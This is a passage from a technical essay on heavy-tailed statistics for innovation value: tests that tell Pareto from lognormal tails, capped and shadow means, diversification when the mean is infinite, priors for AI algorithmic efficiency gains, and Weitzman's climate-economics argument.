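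This relationship also leads to a simpler and more powerful test, which Malevergne and colleagues take from del Castillo and Puig. If the tail is Pareto, the logarithms ln(x/u) of values above the threshold follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation equals their mean. If the tail is lognormal, they follow a truncated normal distribution, and their standard deviation is smaller than their mean. The test statistic is the standard deviation divided by the mean, capped at one, and a value well below one is evidence for the lognormal. No other unbiased test detects a lognormal tail more often.

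The logarithms of the ten values from 1.1 to 80 have a mean of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 1.33, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.98. This ratio is not evidence against a Pareto tail, but ten values are too few to provide much evidence against one.

For a lognormal, the expected ratio depends only on how much of the distribution lies above the threshold, and σ makes no difference. In large samples from a Pareto tail, the ratio has a standard error of about 1/√k, where k is the number of tail observations. This gives the approximate sample sizes for a test at the 5% level:

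| Share of the lognormal above the threshold | Expected ratio | Tail observations for a 50% chance of detection | For an 80% chance | Whole sample for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.76 | 45 | 75 | 150 |
| Top quarter | 0.82 | 90 | 150 | 600 |
| Top tenth | 0.87 | 160 | 290 | 2,900 |

The test would detect a lognormal only about a quarter of the time with the 81 tail observations in the German patents, and even less often with Harvard's 30. The university tails are large enough for the test, but they include about half of the licences. A rejection there would show only that no Pareto tail starts as low as the median, and few people would claim that one does.

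Failing to reject the Pareto is thus weak evidence for it unless the tail contains many observations. *Sales Distribution of Consumer Electronics* (2010) applied the test to 68 observations, did not reject the Pareto, and concluded that a power law fitted the top of the sales distribution well. If those 68 had been the top quarter of a lognormal sample, the test would still have failed to reject the Pareto more than half the time.

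Research on US city sizes shows how a larger sample can help distinguish the two tails. Eeckhout had argued that city populations in the 2000 census were lognormal, while Levy had argued that the largest 0.6% of cities followed a Pareto. Malevergne and colleagues ran the test at many thresholds. For the largest 1,000 or so cities, the test did not reject the Pareto, and the Hill estimate stayed near 1.4. When they included smaller cities, the test clearly rejected the Pareto. In ten samples simulated from Eeckhout's lognormal, with σ = 1.25, the Hill estimate never stabilized.

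With 1,000 observations from roughly the top 5% of a lognormal, the test would have rejected the Pareto almost every time, so the failure to reject here is substantial evidence against a lognormal. The largest tail in Scherer and colleagues' table has 285 observations.

Many patent surveys also record values only in classes. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* adapts all three steps of the procedure to such data and finds that wide classes reduce the power to tell the shapes apart. Two classes above the threshold are enough to estimate α, but testing for a bend takes at least three, because some value of α always matches two counts exactly.

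### What growth processes suggest

When the data fit both shapes about equally well, how the values arise may be a reason to prefer one. If company values are multiplied each month by independent random factors, their distribution approaches a lognormal. Economists call this proportional growth Gibrat's law. The distribution never stabilises, because its σ keeps growing.

A small change to this process produces a Pareto tail. Malevergne and colleagues describe a version in which each period adds a small positive amount as well:

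new value = a × old value + ε,

where a is the random growth factor and ε keeps values from shrinking towards zero. If the average of ln a is negative, the distribution settles down, and its tail index is the α for which the average of a^α equals one. However small ε is, the tail is Pareto. Most values drift downwards and ε replenishes them, so there are always new candidates for a rare run of high growth.

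The index is below one if a typical value shrinks while the average growth factor exceeds one. The monthly growth figures in Scherer and colleagues' simulation of high-technology companies meet this condition. With a floor on values, this growth would eventually produce a Pareto tail with an index of about 0.4.

However, "eventually" would mean a century or more, because the monthly drift is small compared with the noise. Real start-ups also have no floor, since many go bankrupt. For ten-year-old companies, growth of this kind points to a lognormal.

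Random stopping is a more plausible route to a Pareto tail for patents and licences. Suppose that a licence's yearly income grows by 20% a year and that each year there is a 12% chance that a newer technology ends the growth. Income takes 12.6 years to grow tenfold, and 20% of licences last that long. The same 20% applies to each further tenfold increase, so the tail is Pareto with α = 0.7. In general,

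α = −ln(1 − chance of stopping) / ln(1 + growth rate).

The weak point is the assumption that growth can continue at the same rate for decades, since sales of a product usually level off once most potential customers have it.

Success that attracts more success doesn't guarantee a Pareto tail either. In Sanditov's model of patent citations, a patent's chance of receiving the next citation rises with the number it already has. Sanditov found that the model fitted European and US citation counts surprisingly well. But if that chance rises linearly and the set of patents is fixed, the counts approach a negative binomial distribution, whose tail is thinner than any power law. A Pareto tail would require another condition, such as a steady stream of new patents, which gives the oldest far longer than the rest to accumulate citations.

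Scherer and colleagues checked the proportional-growth explanation against the share prices of 53 companies. Monthly price changes looked close to a random walk, and only six companies clearly continued an early upward trend. If values are lognormal, their logarithms should have skewness of 0 and kurtosis of 3. The companies' figures for 1995 were −0.03 and 3.09, and chance could easily explain differences that small.

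The logarithms of a pure Pareto would have a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, so these figures rule out a Pareto across the whole range. They are weak evidence about the top 13 companies. The slope for those 13 was 0.72, compared with 1.00 for the top quarter in the proportional-growth simulation, but with so few companies the difference could easily be due to chance.

They also tried to build the distribution from the stages of an innovation project. In the simplest version, 156 simulated firms had random probabilities of technical success, of reaching the market and of financial success, averaging 57%, 65% and 74%. When these three probabilities were multiplied by a fixed profit, the top tenth of firms had only 24% of the total, and the slope for the top quarter was 4.33. Uncertainty about success at each stage cannot by itself explain why innovation returns are so unequal.

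Scherer and colleagues ran a richer model that added rival firms, first-mover advantages, price competition and obsolescence. They ran it 40 times under different assumptions, with about 120 innovations in each run. The results came closest to real data when the available profits were very unequal and the number of competitors did not depend on those profits. Even then, the lowest slope for the top quarter was 1.10, and the top tenth held at most 56% of the value. That resembles the drug data, but the value of patents is much more concentrated.

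The model was unlikely to produce an index below one, because its profit opportunities came from the sizes of US manufacturing industries, which had a slope of 1.41 for the top quarter, and each innovation's sales levelled off as it filled its market. The simulations cannot settle whether real innovations face a similar ceiling, which is the question in dispute.

The case against the Pareto is weaker if patents raise or lower one another's value, for example because two inventions work only together or compete for the same customers. In the simulation that bent a pure Pareto with α = 0.5 into a concave curve, Scherer and colleagues changed each value according to its two neighbours:

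new value = own value + N × (previous value + next value),

where N is a normal random number with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.33. When they allowed only positive effects, drawn from a uniform distribution, the plots bent only slightly.

The bend comes mainly from the smaller values. A minor patent next to an enormous one can gain or lose many times its own value, while the enormous one hardly changes. The far tail keeps its index of 0.5, because a very large new value still requires at least one very large original value. The plot of all the patents can therefore be concave even if the mean is infinite, and only the curvature among the most valuable patents helps show whether it is.

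## How to get usable numbers when the fitted mean is infinite

Even if the most valuable innovations follow a Pareto tail with an index below one, an infinite average can't be used in a budget. Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Some argue that the true mean must be finite because the world is finite, and that the infinite mean is an artefact of the fitted curve. Others keep the infinite-mean model but stop using the mean.

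### The case for a finite mean and the reply

In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) argue that the true mean is finite because the quantity being measured has an upper limit. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a company's sales cannot exceed the output of the economy. Such a limit makes the variance finite too, so in their view treating the quantity as a power law is strictly a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the limit may lie far above every value in the data, and below it a bounded tail looks almost the same as an unbounded one.

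Chen and Wang accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models, partly because these often fit the data better. They also repeat Benoit Mandelbrot's point that a sample's finite average cannot rule out an infinite mean, since the average may keep rising as the sample grows. They warn that adding a bound or a thinner tail "may give varying or even misleading results".

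Mandelbrot's point is sound, but it doesn't show that the mean is infinite. If α = 0.7 and no value can exceed a million times the minimum, the cap makes little difference until a sample contains roughly 16,000 draws. So the average can keep rising as the sample grows even if a distant upper limit makes the mean finite.

The argument from fit has a similar weakness, because a Pareto curve capped far beyond the data fits them as well as an uncapped one. A good fit is therefore evidence against thin-tailed models but not against a distant cap. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, concede that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean distribution generated any real data set.

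The finite-world argument is also correct, but knowing that a mean is finite is of little use without knowing how large it is.

### The mean under a cap

Take a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and discard all values above a cap H. The remaining values have total probability 1 − H^(−α), so their density is αx^(−α−1)/(1 − H^(−α)). Multiplying by x and integrating from 1 to H gives

mean = α/(1 − α) · (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − H^(−α)).

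At α = 1 the formula becomes ln H/(1 − 1/H).

| Tail index α | Mean with a cap of 1,000 | Cap of one million | Cap of one billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 16 | 145 | 1,170 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 27 | 62 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 11 |
| 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The cap hardly affects the mean at α = 1.3, but at α = 0.7 each tenfold increase in a high cap doubles the mean. The effect changes gradually around α = 1. With a cap of 1,000, the mean is 9.0 at α = 0.9 and 5.5 at α = 1.1, so two analysts could give fairly similar advice even if one fitted an infinite mean and the other a finite one.

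Suppose that innovations worth at least $1 million follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7. Their average value is $145 million if none can be worth more than $1 trillion, and $584 million if the limit is $100 trillion. So if α is right, an analyst who can justify a cap to within a factor of 100 knows the mean to within a factor of about four.

Chen and Wang warn that a badly chosen cap can mislead. The largest value in the sample is usually far too low a cap. For 100 draws with α = 0.7 and a minimum of 1, it is typically about 720. A cap of 720 gives a mean of about 15, which is a tenth of the correct mean if the true limit is a million.

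The sample average is also a poor guide. With a cap of one million, 89% of the mean comes from values above 1,000, and 45% of samples of 100 draws contain no such value. Reducing the standard error of the sample average to 10% of the mean would take about 160,000 draws. Even with a cap of 1,000, it would take about 1,500 draws, which is more than the number of observations in any data set Scherer and colleagues collected.

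### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo propose a smoother way to impose a limit. They call the result the shadow mean, because the data do not show it directly. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a lower bound L and an upper bound H for the real variable Y.
2. Replace each value y with z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)). This stretches the range from L to H into one that runs from L to infinity.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the z values, with tail index α and scale β. An α below one causes no difficulty here, because z has no upper limit and its mean may be infinite.
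4. Convert back to the original scale with y = H − (H − L)e^((L − z)/H), and average y over the fitted distribution.

If the fitted tail starts at L, the last step gives

shadow mean = L + (H − L) · e^(s/H) · (s/H)^α · Γ(1 − α, s/H),

where s = αβ and Γ(a, x) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a−1)e^(−t) from x to infinity.

With L = 1 and H = 1,000, the second step turns 10 into 10.05, 100 into 105, 500 into 693 and 999 into about 6,900. Values well below the limit hardly change, so the estimate of α is nearly the same as without the transformation.

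The analyst has to supply the limit H, because the method does not estimate it. The ten values from 1.1 to 80 used in earlier examples average 11.7, but their shadow mean is about 18 if H is 1,000 and about 99 if H is one million. The ten values give no reason to prefer either limit, and tests for truncation help only when a sample comes close to its limit.

Some quantities have a well-known upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as the bound for disease deaths in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) and for war casualties in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). For wars with more than 145,000 casualties, the shadow standard deviation was about 308 million, three times the sample figure. They cautioned that a standard deviation is unreliable for tails this heavy, even when it is finite.

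Innovations have no comparable limit. Annual output limits what a company can sell in one year, but an innovation can produce benefits for generations.

The way an analyst imposes the cap also affects the mean, though less than its level does. For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 0.7, three methods give these results:

| Method | Mean with a cap of 1,000 | Mean with a cap of one million |
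|---|---|---|
| Discard values above the cap | 16 | 145 |
| Compress values smoothly (shadow mean) | 21 | 186 |
| Set values above the cap equal to it | 24 | 208 |

Taleb and Cirillo write that discarding values gives a higher mean than their shadow mean, especially when α is below one. With the same α in both formulas, discarding values gives a lower mean. Their statement may still hold in practice, because α is estimated separately for the truncated model and is usually lower. If the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the truncated mean for a cap of 1,000 rises from 16 to 23, which is above the shadow mean of 21 at α = 0.7.

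They also object that discarding values above H makes the density drop abruptly from a positive value just below H to zero above it. The shadow method avoids this drop, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about H.

### The weight of the largest draw

A mean is hard to use when α is below one partly because a single draw can make up much of the total. Let M be the largest of many draws. For any fraction t between zero and one, the average number of other draws between tM and M is t^(−α) − 1. Adding up their sizes gives

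∫ t · αt^(−α−1) dt = α/(1 − α), with t running from 0 to 1,

as a multiple of M. Including M itself, the expected ratio of the total to the largest draw tends to 1/(1 − α). This is 2 at α = 0.5, 3.3 at α = 0.7 and 10 at α = 0.9.

Darling (1952), in *The influence of the maximum term*, shows that this ratio tends to one for tails heavier than any power law, so one draw makes up nearly the whole total. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, credits the result for α between zero and one to Bingham and Teugels, and proves that the largest draw contributes more when α is smaller.

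Nguyen's formula for the distribution of the ratio also gives the largest draw's average share of the total. As the sample grows, this share levels off at about 63% for α = 0.5, 45% for α = 0.7 and 22% for α = 0.9. If the mean is finite, the share shrinks to zero, as Nguyen notes from earlier work. A capped distribution has a finite mean, but its largest draw can keep a big share until the sample is large enough to reach the cap repeatedly.

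The IPO data from Scherer and colleagues show how much one case can matter. By the end of 1995, their 110 notional investments of $1,000 each were worth $534,580 in total. The same money in the NASDAQ index would have grown to $501,908, so the companies beat the index by about 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Including Microsoft, which their original search missed, would have raised the lead to about 31%.

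Anyone who reports an average from data like these should therefore also report the average recalculated without the largest case. If the two figures lead to different decisions, the average is a poor basis for deciding.

### Portfolios of gains and losses

Scherer and colleagues warn that if α is below one, larger portfolios do not steady the average return. Recent theorems add that spreading a fixed stake also makes large totals more likely. The simplest example has α = 1 and a minimum of 1. A single draw exceeds x with probability 1/x, while the average of two independent draws exceeds x with probability

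1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²).

The extra term is positive for every x above 1. At x = 10, it raises the probability from 10% to 11.5%. The effect is larger for heavier tails. At α = 0.5, the chance of exceeding 100 rises from 10% for one draw to 14.1% for the average of two.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang had proved the general result in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022). For independent Pareto variables with the same α of at most one, and positive weights θ₁, …, θₙ that add up to one,

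P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

for every x above the minimum. At very high thresholds, an equal split over n draws multiplies the probability by about n^(1−α). At α = 0.7 that is a factor of 2 for ten draws and 4 for a hundred.

If the mean is finite, the average of several draws cannot be more likely than a single draw to exceed every threshold. If it were, its mean would be higher than that of a single draw, but averaging leaves a finite mean unchanged. This argument fails when the mean is infinite, because both means are then infinite and neither is higher.

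For losses, the result overturns the usual case for insurance pools. An insurer that exchanges one whole risk for equal shares in ten such risks becomes more likely to lose more than any given amount. For gains, the same inequality favours spreading bets. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that a more even split makes profits above any given level more likely. Any investor who prefers more money to less should therefore diversify, even one who enjoys risk. Chen and Wang explain that when the mean is finite, only risk-averse investors have a reason to spread their money over identical independent bets.

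For most practical purposes, the advice to spread bets still holds when values are capped. Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that if values above a cap count as equal to it, the inequality holds for thresholds up to the cap multiplied by the smallest weight. With ten equal stakes and a cap of one million, that covers every threshold up to 100,000, which a single draw exceeds only about once in 3,200 times at α = 0.7. The order must reverse somewhere above 100,000, because the average of ten draws reaches the cap only if all ten do, which happens far less often than a single draw reaching it.

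Chen and Wang describe a "nondiversification trap" for capped losses, in which pooling a few risks is worse than holding one, but pooling a great many is better. An insurer that cannot pool that many may then prefer not to diversify at all.

An estimated index below one does not guarantee these results. Liu and Mao (2026) prove in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* that two variables can have the same extreme tail while only one obeys the inequality, because the inequality also depends on smaller values. Chen, Embrechts and Wang extend the inequality to data that are Pareto only above a threshold, but they require that the values below the threshold are not too small. Innovation data flatten at low values, so an analyst would have to check this condition. Projects that usually return nothing are less of a problem, since Chen, Hu and colleagues cover Pareto gains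 that occur only if a triggering event happens.

Diversification can help even when these conditions fail. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) shows that diversification always raises the chance of exceeding sufficiently small thresholds, whether or not the mean is finite. For some variables with infinite means, it raises the chance of exceeding every threshold.

The theorems also assume that a tenth of the stake buys a tenth of the gain. That is true of shares in start-ups, but a laboratory that gives each of ten projects a tenth of the money it needs may get no results from any of them. Positive dependence between projects can also weaken the benefit of spreading bets, and there is no benefit if all the projects succeed or fail together.

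### What to report

Medians, other quantiles and the probability of exceeding a given value stay finite when the mean is infinite. The table gives these figures for a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 and minimum 1. Applying a cap means discarding all higher values.

| Quantity | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of one million | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Geometric mean | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
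| 90th percentile | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| 99th percentile | 314 | 713 | 720 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 3.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Mean | 16 | 145 | infinite |

Only the mean changes much between a cap of one million and no cap. The 99th percentile is sensitive to a cap of 1,000 because it lies close to that cap.

The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm. For a pure Pareto distribution it equals e^(1/α) times the minimum, which is finite for any positive α. Daniel Bernoulli used the same idea in 1738 to give the St Petersburg game a finite value by assuming that players care about the logarithm of their wealth. The geometric mean suits gains that multiply together, but it would mislead someone adding up royalties, because it gives little weight to the few licences that earn most of the money.

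Quantiles are also limited by sample size. A sample of 100 can support an estimate of the 90th percentile, but an estimate of the 99.9th depends on the fitted curve, and a Pareto and a lognormal may give very different values there. An average over the top few percent is no substitute for a quantile. Financial regulators use such an average, called expected shortfall, but Chen and Wang point out that it can be infinite when losses have an infinite mean.

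Some decisions still require a mean, such as whether a programme's expected benefits exceed its costs. The report should then give the cap, the reason for choosing it, and how much of the mean comes from values beyond the data.

Working backwards from the decision is often easier. If each project costs 50 times the minimum payoff and α is 0.7, the mean payoff equals the cost when payoffs are capped at about 32,000 times the minimum. The analyst then only has to judge whether larger payoffs are possible. If they are, the average payoff exceeds the cost. A single project still has only about a 6% chance of recovering its cost, which may matter more to someone who can afford just a few.

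## What an infinite-mean prior predicts for future algorithmic gains

Researchers have measured only a few gains in AI training efficiency, so a forecaster might start from a prior, a distribution chosen before looking at those gains, and take its tail index α from patents or licences. If α is 0.7, the expected gain from the next innovation is infinite. The prior's other predictions are finite and barely change when α moves from just below one to just above it.

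### Multipliers and orders of magnitude

If compute-equivalent gains follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α and a minimum of 1 (no saving), the natural logarithm of the gain has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which is finite for every α. In orders of magnitude, this mean is 0.43/α. At α = 0.7, an innovation adds 0.62 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 4.2, even though the mean gain is infinite.

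If innovations work together without overlapping, their gains multiply, so the logarithms add. At α = 0.7, ten innovations would bring 6.2 orders of magnitude on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The largest of the ten would supply about 29% of that total, while the largest of a hundred would supply only about 5% of theirs. Royalties add directly, so with the same α the largest is about 45% of the total however many there are.

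Whether the infinite mean matters therefore depends on what the forecaster needs to know. If a laboratory has a fixed compute budget, its effective compute is that budget times the gain, which has an infinite expected value. If it instead aims for a fixed level of performance, it saves a share 1 − 1/gain of its compute. That share cannot exceed 100%, and its average is 1/(1 + α), or 59% at α = 0.7.

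The logarithm of the gain is probably the better scale for the capability of the resulting model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If efficiency gains count the same as extra compute, an innovation drawn from the prior with α = 0.7 adds 9.3 points on average. But their equations define capability as e raised to the index. On that scale, capability grows as the gain to the power 6.5, so its mean would be infinite even if gains had a tail index of 6.

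A much more extreme prior would give the logarithms of the gains a Pareto tail with an index of one or less. Expected progress would then be infinite even when measured in orders of magnitude, and a single advance could outweigh all the others combined. Suppose every innovation brings a gain of at least 0.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.26, and the tail index of the logarithm is 0.7. One innovation in five would then bring a factor of ten or more, and one in 25 would bring a factor of at least ten billion. The published exponents describe values, not their logarithms, so they don't support this prior.

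The forecaster also has to specify the scale of compute at which the gain applies and the older method it is measured against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that when gains depend on scale, progress can look unbounded relative to one reference algorithm and nonexistent relative to another.

If gains depend on scale, α can fall below one as compute grows. Suppose an innovation's gain is (C/C₀)^b, where C is the training compute and C₀ is the scale at which the innovation makes no difference. If b varies between innovations with an exponential distribution of mean 0.1, the gains are Pareto with α = 10/ln(C/C₀). The tail index is 1.45 at a thousand times C₀. At a million times C₀ it is 0.72, so the same innovations now have an infinite mean gain.

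### Carrying an exponent over from money

The exponents for patents and licences describe money. If an innovation's value grows as its gain to the power γ, then

tail index of the gain = γ × tail index of the value.

A forecaster who applies the value index of 0.7 directly to algorithmic gains assumes that γ = 1, so that a tenfold gain is worth ten times as much as no gain. With γ = 0.5 the gain's index would be 0.35, and with γ = 2 it would be 1.4, which implies a finite mean. If value rose only with the logarithm of the gain, a value index of 0.7 would give the extreme prior in which one innovation in 25 brings ten orders of magnitude.

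Nobody has a good estimate of γ. Cunningham and colleagues separate the link between algorithmic efficiency and capability from the link between capability and economic output, and they find little direct evidence on how strong the second link is. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also discuss the possibility that AI systems improve quickly at narrow tasks such as optimising algorithms while their wider economic usefulness grows slowly, in which case large efficiency gains could add little value.

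Market size is another problem, because a patent's value depends on how many people want the product as well as how much better it is. As with citations, the factor with the heavier tail determines the tail index, so a value index of 0.7 could come entirely from market sizes. For example, an innovation that reduces compute use cannot save a company more than its compute bill, so if the amounts of money saved have a heavy tail, compute bills must have one too.

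If gains and market sizes are independent, the value index therefore sets only a lower limit on the gain index for a given γ. With γ = 1, a value index of 0.7 is compatible with a gain index of 0.7 or 3, or with gains that have no power-law tail. A forecaster who uses 0.7 for gains is assuming the heaviest tail that the value index allows.

### Records and the best of N draws

In a Pareto distribution with index α, the ratio of each record to the previous one is also Pareto, with the same index and a minimum of 1. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues, 2026) uses this property, along with the number of near-misses after each record, to estimate α. The ratios are independent, so a run of small improvements doesn't make the next one more likely to be small. The median ratio is 2^(1/α), and the chance of at least a tenfold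 jump is 10^(−α).

The best of N draws grows roughly as N^(1/α). Its median is exactly

(1 − 2^(−1/N))^(−1/α)

times the minimum.

| Tail index α | Median jump at a new record | Chance that a new record is at least tenfold | Median best of 10 draws | Best of 20 | Best of 100 | Mean of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 32% | 223 | 862 | 21,000 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 20% | 48 | 125 | 1,220 | infinite |
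| 0.9 | 2.2 | 13% | 20 | 43 | 252 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 | 22 | 92 | 11 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 5% | 8 | 13 | 46 | 4.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 1% | 4 | 5 | 12 | 2.0 |

Only the last column jumps as α passes one. The median best of 20 draws falls from 43 at α = 0.9 to 22 at α = 1.1, a smaller change than the one between 0.7 and 0.9. The finite mean of 11 at α = 1.1 isn't much more useful than an infinite one, because half of it comes from gains above 1,024, which occur about once in 2,000 draws.

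These figures assume that every innovation saves something and lies in the Pareto tail. If the tail starts at a gain of 1.5 and only one idea in five reaches it, the best of 100 ideas is roughly 1.5 times the best of 20 draws from a Pareto distribution starting at 1. At α = 0.7, this lowers the best gain from 1,220 to about 190.

The 20% chance of a tenfold jump applies only when a draw sets a new record. After 20 independent draws, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of setting a record, whatever α is. At α = 0.7, its chance of beating the old record at least tenfold is therefore only about 1%. Over the next 20 draws, the chance of a new record is 50%, and the chance of beating the old one at least tenfold is about one in six.

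The margin by which new records beat old ones helps distinguish a Pareto tail from a thinner one. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) note that new records in the 100-metre dash are usually close to the old ones. The same is true of hurricane intensity, where the record central pressure of 2015 was only 1.1% below the previous record. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) contrasts this with creative work, where the ratio of successive maxima does not converge to one when quality is Pareto.

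A wide lognormal lies in between. With σ = 2.5, the chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one is about 10% when the old record is at the top 5% of the distribution, 6% at the top 1%, and 3% at the top 0.1%. Under a Pareto prior with α = 0.7, that chance stays at 20% however high the old record is. A forecaster would need a long series of records to tell the two priors apart.

### Dependent draws and the depletion of ideas

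All the forecasts for N draws assume that the draws are independent and that their distribution never changes. The draws are not independent if the ideas are related. If 20 innovations are close variants of five ideas, the median value of the best one at α = 0.7 is about 19 instead of 125.

Under a Pareto prior, records become harder to beat even if the distribution of gains never changes. A tenfold higher record takes about 10^α times as many draws, or five times as many at α = 0.7. With depletion, the distribution does change and the gains themselves also shrink, perhaps because researchers try the most promising ideas first or because a new method fixes an inefficiency that an older one has already removed.

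Suppose that each innovation lowers the average logarithm of the next gain by 10%. If α starts at 0.7, the fifth innovation has a tail index of 1.07 and therefore a finite mean. Expected progress from all future innovations combined is then limited to 6.2 orders of magnitude. If the supply of draws is not depleted, the first ten innovations would yield about 4.0 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 6.2 without the shrinkage.

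There is some evidence that one of the assumptions fails. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues have research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripling each year. If effort produced draws at a constant rate and the gains multiplied, the number of orders of magnitude gained per year would also triple annually. Efficiency has instead grown at a fairly steady rate. So either each unit of effort produces fewer innovations than before, the gains are shrinking, or new methods mostly replace old ones instead of adding to them.

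If new methods only replace old ones, efficiency equals the best draw so far and grows as N^(1/α). If efficiency triples when the number of draws triples, then α would be 1, the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean. Cunningham and colleagues also report a higher estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. That would imply α = 0.48 if the number of draws triples each year. These estimates of α are weak, because real training methods combine many innovations and nobody knows how many draws a year of research produces, but they do show that a steady growth rate is compatible with an infinite-mean prior.

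### When the exponent itself is uncertain

A forecaster rarely knows α, so they have to average the forecasts for different values of α, weighting each by the probability of that value. If there is any probability that α is at or below one, the mean of the resulting predictive distribution is infinite, because an average with one infinite term is infinite.

The predictive mean can be infinite even for someone who is certain that α is above one. For a known α above one, the mean is α/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α approaches one. If the probability density of α is positive just above one, the average of these means includes an integral of 1/(α − 1) down to α = 1, which diverges. This happens, for example, if all values of α between 1 and 2 are considered equally likely and no others are possible.

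The divergence is extremely slow, however. If the range of α starts at 1.01 instead of 1, the predictive mean is 5.7, and if it starts at 1.0001, the mean is 10.2. The mean is also finite if the density falls to zero at α = 1. For example, it is 3 if the density rises linearly from there to its highest value at α = 2. No realistic data set could show which of these priors is right, so we can learn very little about the next innovation from whether the predictive mean is finite.

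Uncertainty about α has a bigger effect on the chances of very large gains. Take the ten values from 1.1 to 80 that gave a Hill estimate of 0.73, and treat them as gains. With a standard prior for α, whose density is proportional to 1/α, the predictive survival function is

P(gain > x) = (1 + ln x / S)^(−k),

where k is the number of observations and S is the sum of their logarithms, here 10 and 13.66.

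| Gain | Chance if α is exactly 0.73 | Chance after averaging over α |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 19% | 21% |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 157 | 1 in 60 |
| Above one million | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

Most of the probability far out in the tail comes from the smaller values of α, so the averaged tail is heavier than any power law for any finite number of observations. Even with 1,000 observations and an estimate of 2, which would make an α below one very implausible, the formula gives an infinite mean. The expected logarithm is finite as long as there are at least two observations. For the ten values it is 1.52, compared with 1.37 without the averaging.

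### Weitzman's argument about climate damage

The same mathematics caused a long dispute in climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people today should give up to secure one more unit in the distant future. In a standard model, the answer is proportional to the average of e^(−ηY), where Y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. The expected gain from an innovation is the average of e^Y, where Y is now the logarithm of the gain.

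If Y follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, Weitzman's average is finite. In practice, the standard deviation must be estimated from a limited number of observations. Averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t, whose tails shrink only as a power of Y. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, faster than the tail shrinks, so the average is infinite however many observations there are. Weitzman called a general version of this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should sacrifice almost everything to reduce the risk.

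Weitzman replaced the infinity, which he did not take literally, with a finite number by setting a lowest possible level of consumption. That level depends on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. At η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if the value of a statistical life is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times, which might suit the loss of a whole civilisation. The result then depends heavily on a poorly known number, and Weitzman argued that any other bound would have the same problem. Weitzman (2011) later put more weight on these basic ideas than on the technical form of the theorem.

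*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) replied that the value of one more unit of consumption may become very large as people approach starvation, but not infinite. The paper compared a Pareto and an exponential distribution for future warming, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. If the value of an extra unit has no upper limit, its expected value is 13 times today's under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto.

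If that value stops rising once warming reaches 10°C, Pindyck's formulas give about 12.7 for the exponential and 12.8 for the Pareto. If it stops rising at 8°C, they give 12.2 and 11.0, so the thin-tailed exponential gives the higher figure. With a limit at 20°C, the Pareto gives about 21 and the exponential still gives 13. The limit matters as much as the tail, which supports both Pindyck's reply and Weitzman's complaint about sensitivity to bounds.

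Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the way the theorem handles prior knowledge. Scientists learn about the climate from physics as well as from repeated samples, and Nordhaus used ice-core data to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is very unlikely to exceed about 12°C. The expectation becomes finite if the uncertain parameter is limited in this way, or if the prior gives very large values little enough weight. Weitzman accepted that such a prior works, but replied that the result then depends critically on the prior.

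Some estimates turned out to be less sensitive to the assumed worst case than Weitzman feared. Conte and Kelly report a study in which society would pay 3–5% of consumption to avoid all warming, for any temperature limit between 20 and 50°C, though the study assumed fairly moderate damage. But in another study, people would pay 10% of consumption if the worst case left them with 0.5% of what they have now, and 99% if it left them with a ten-millionth.

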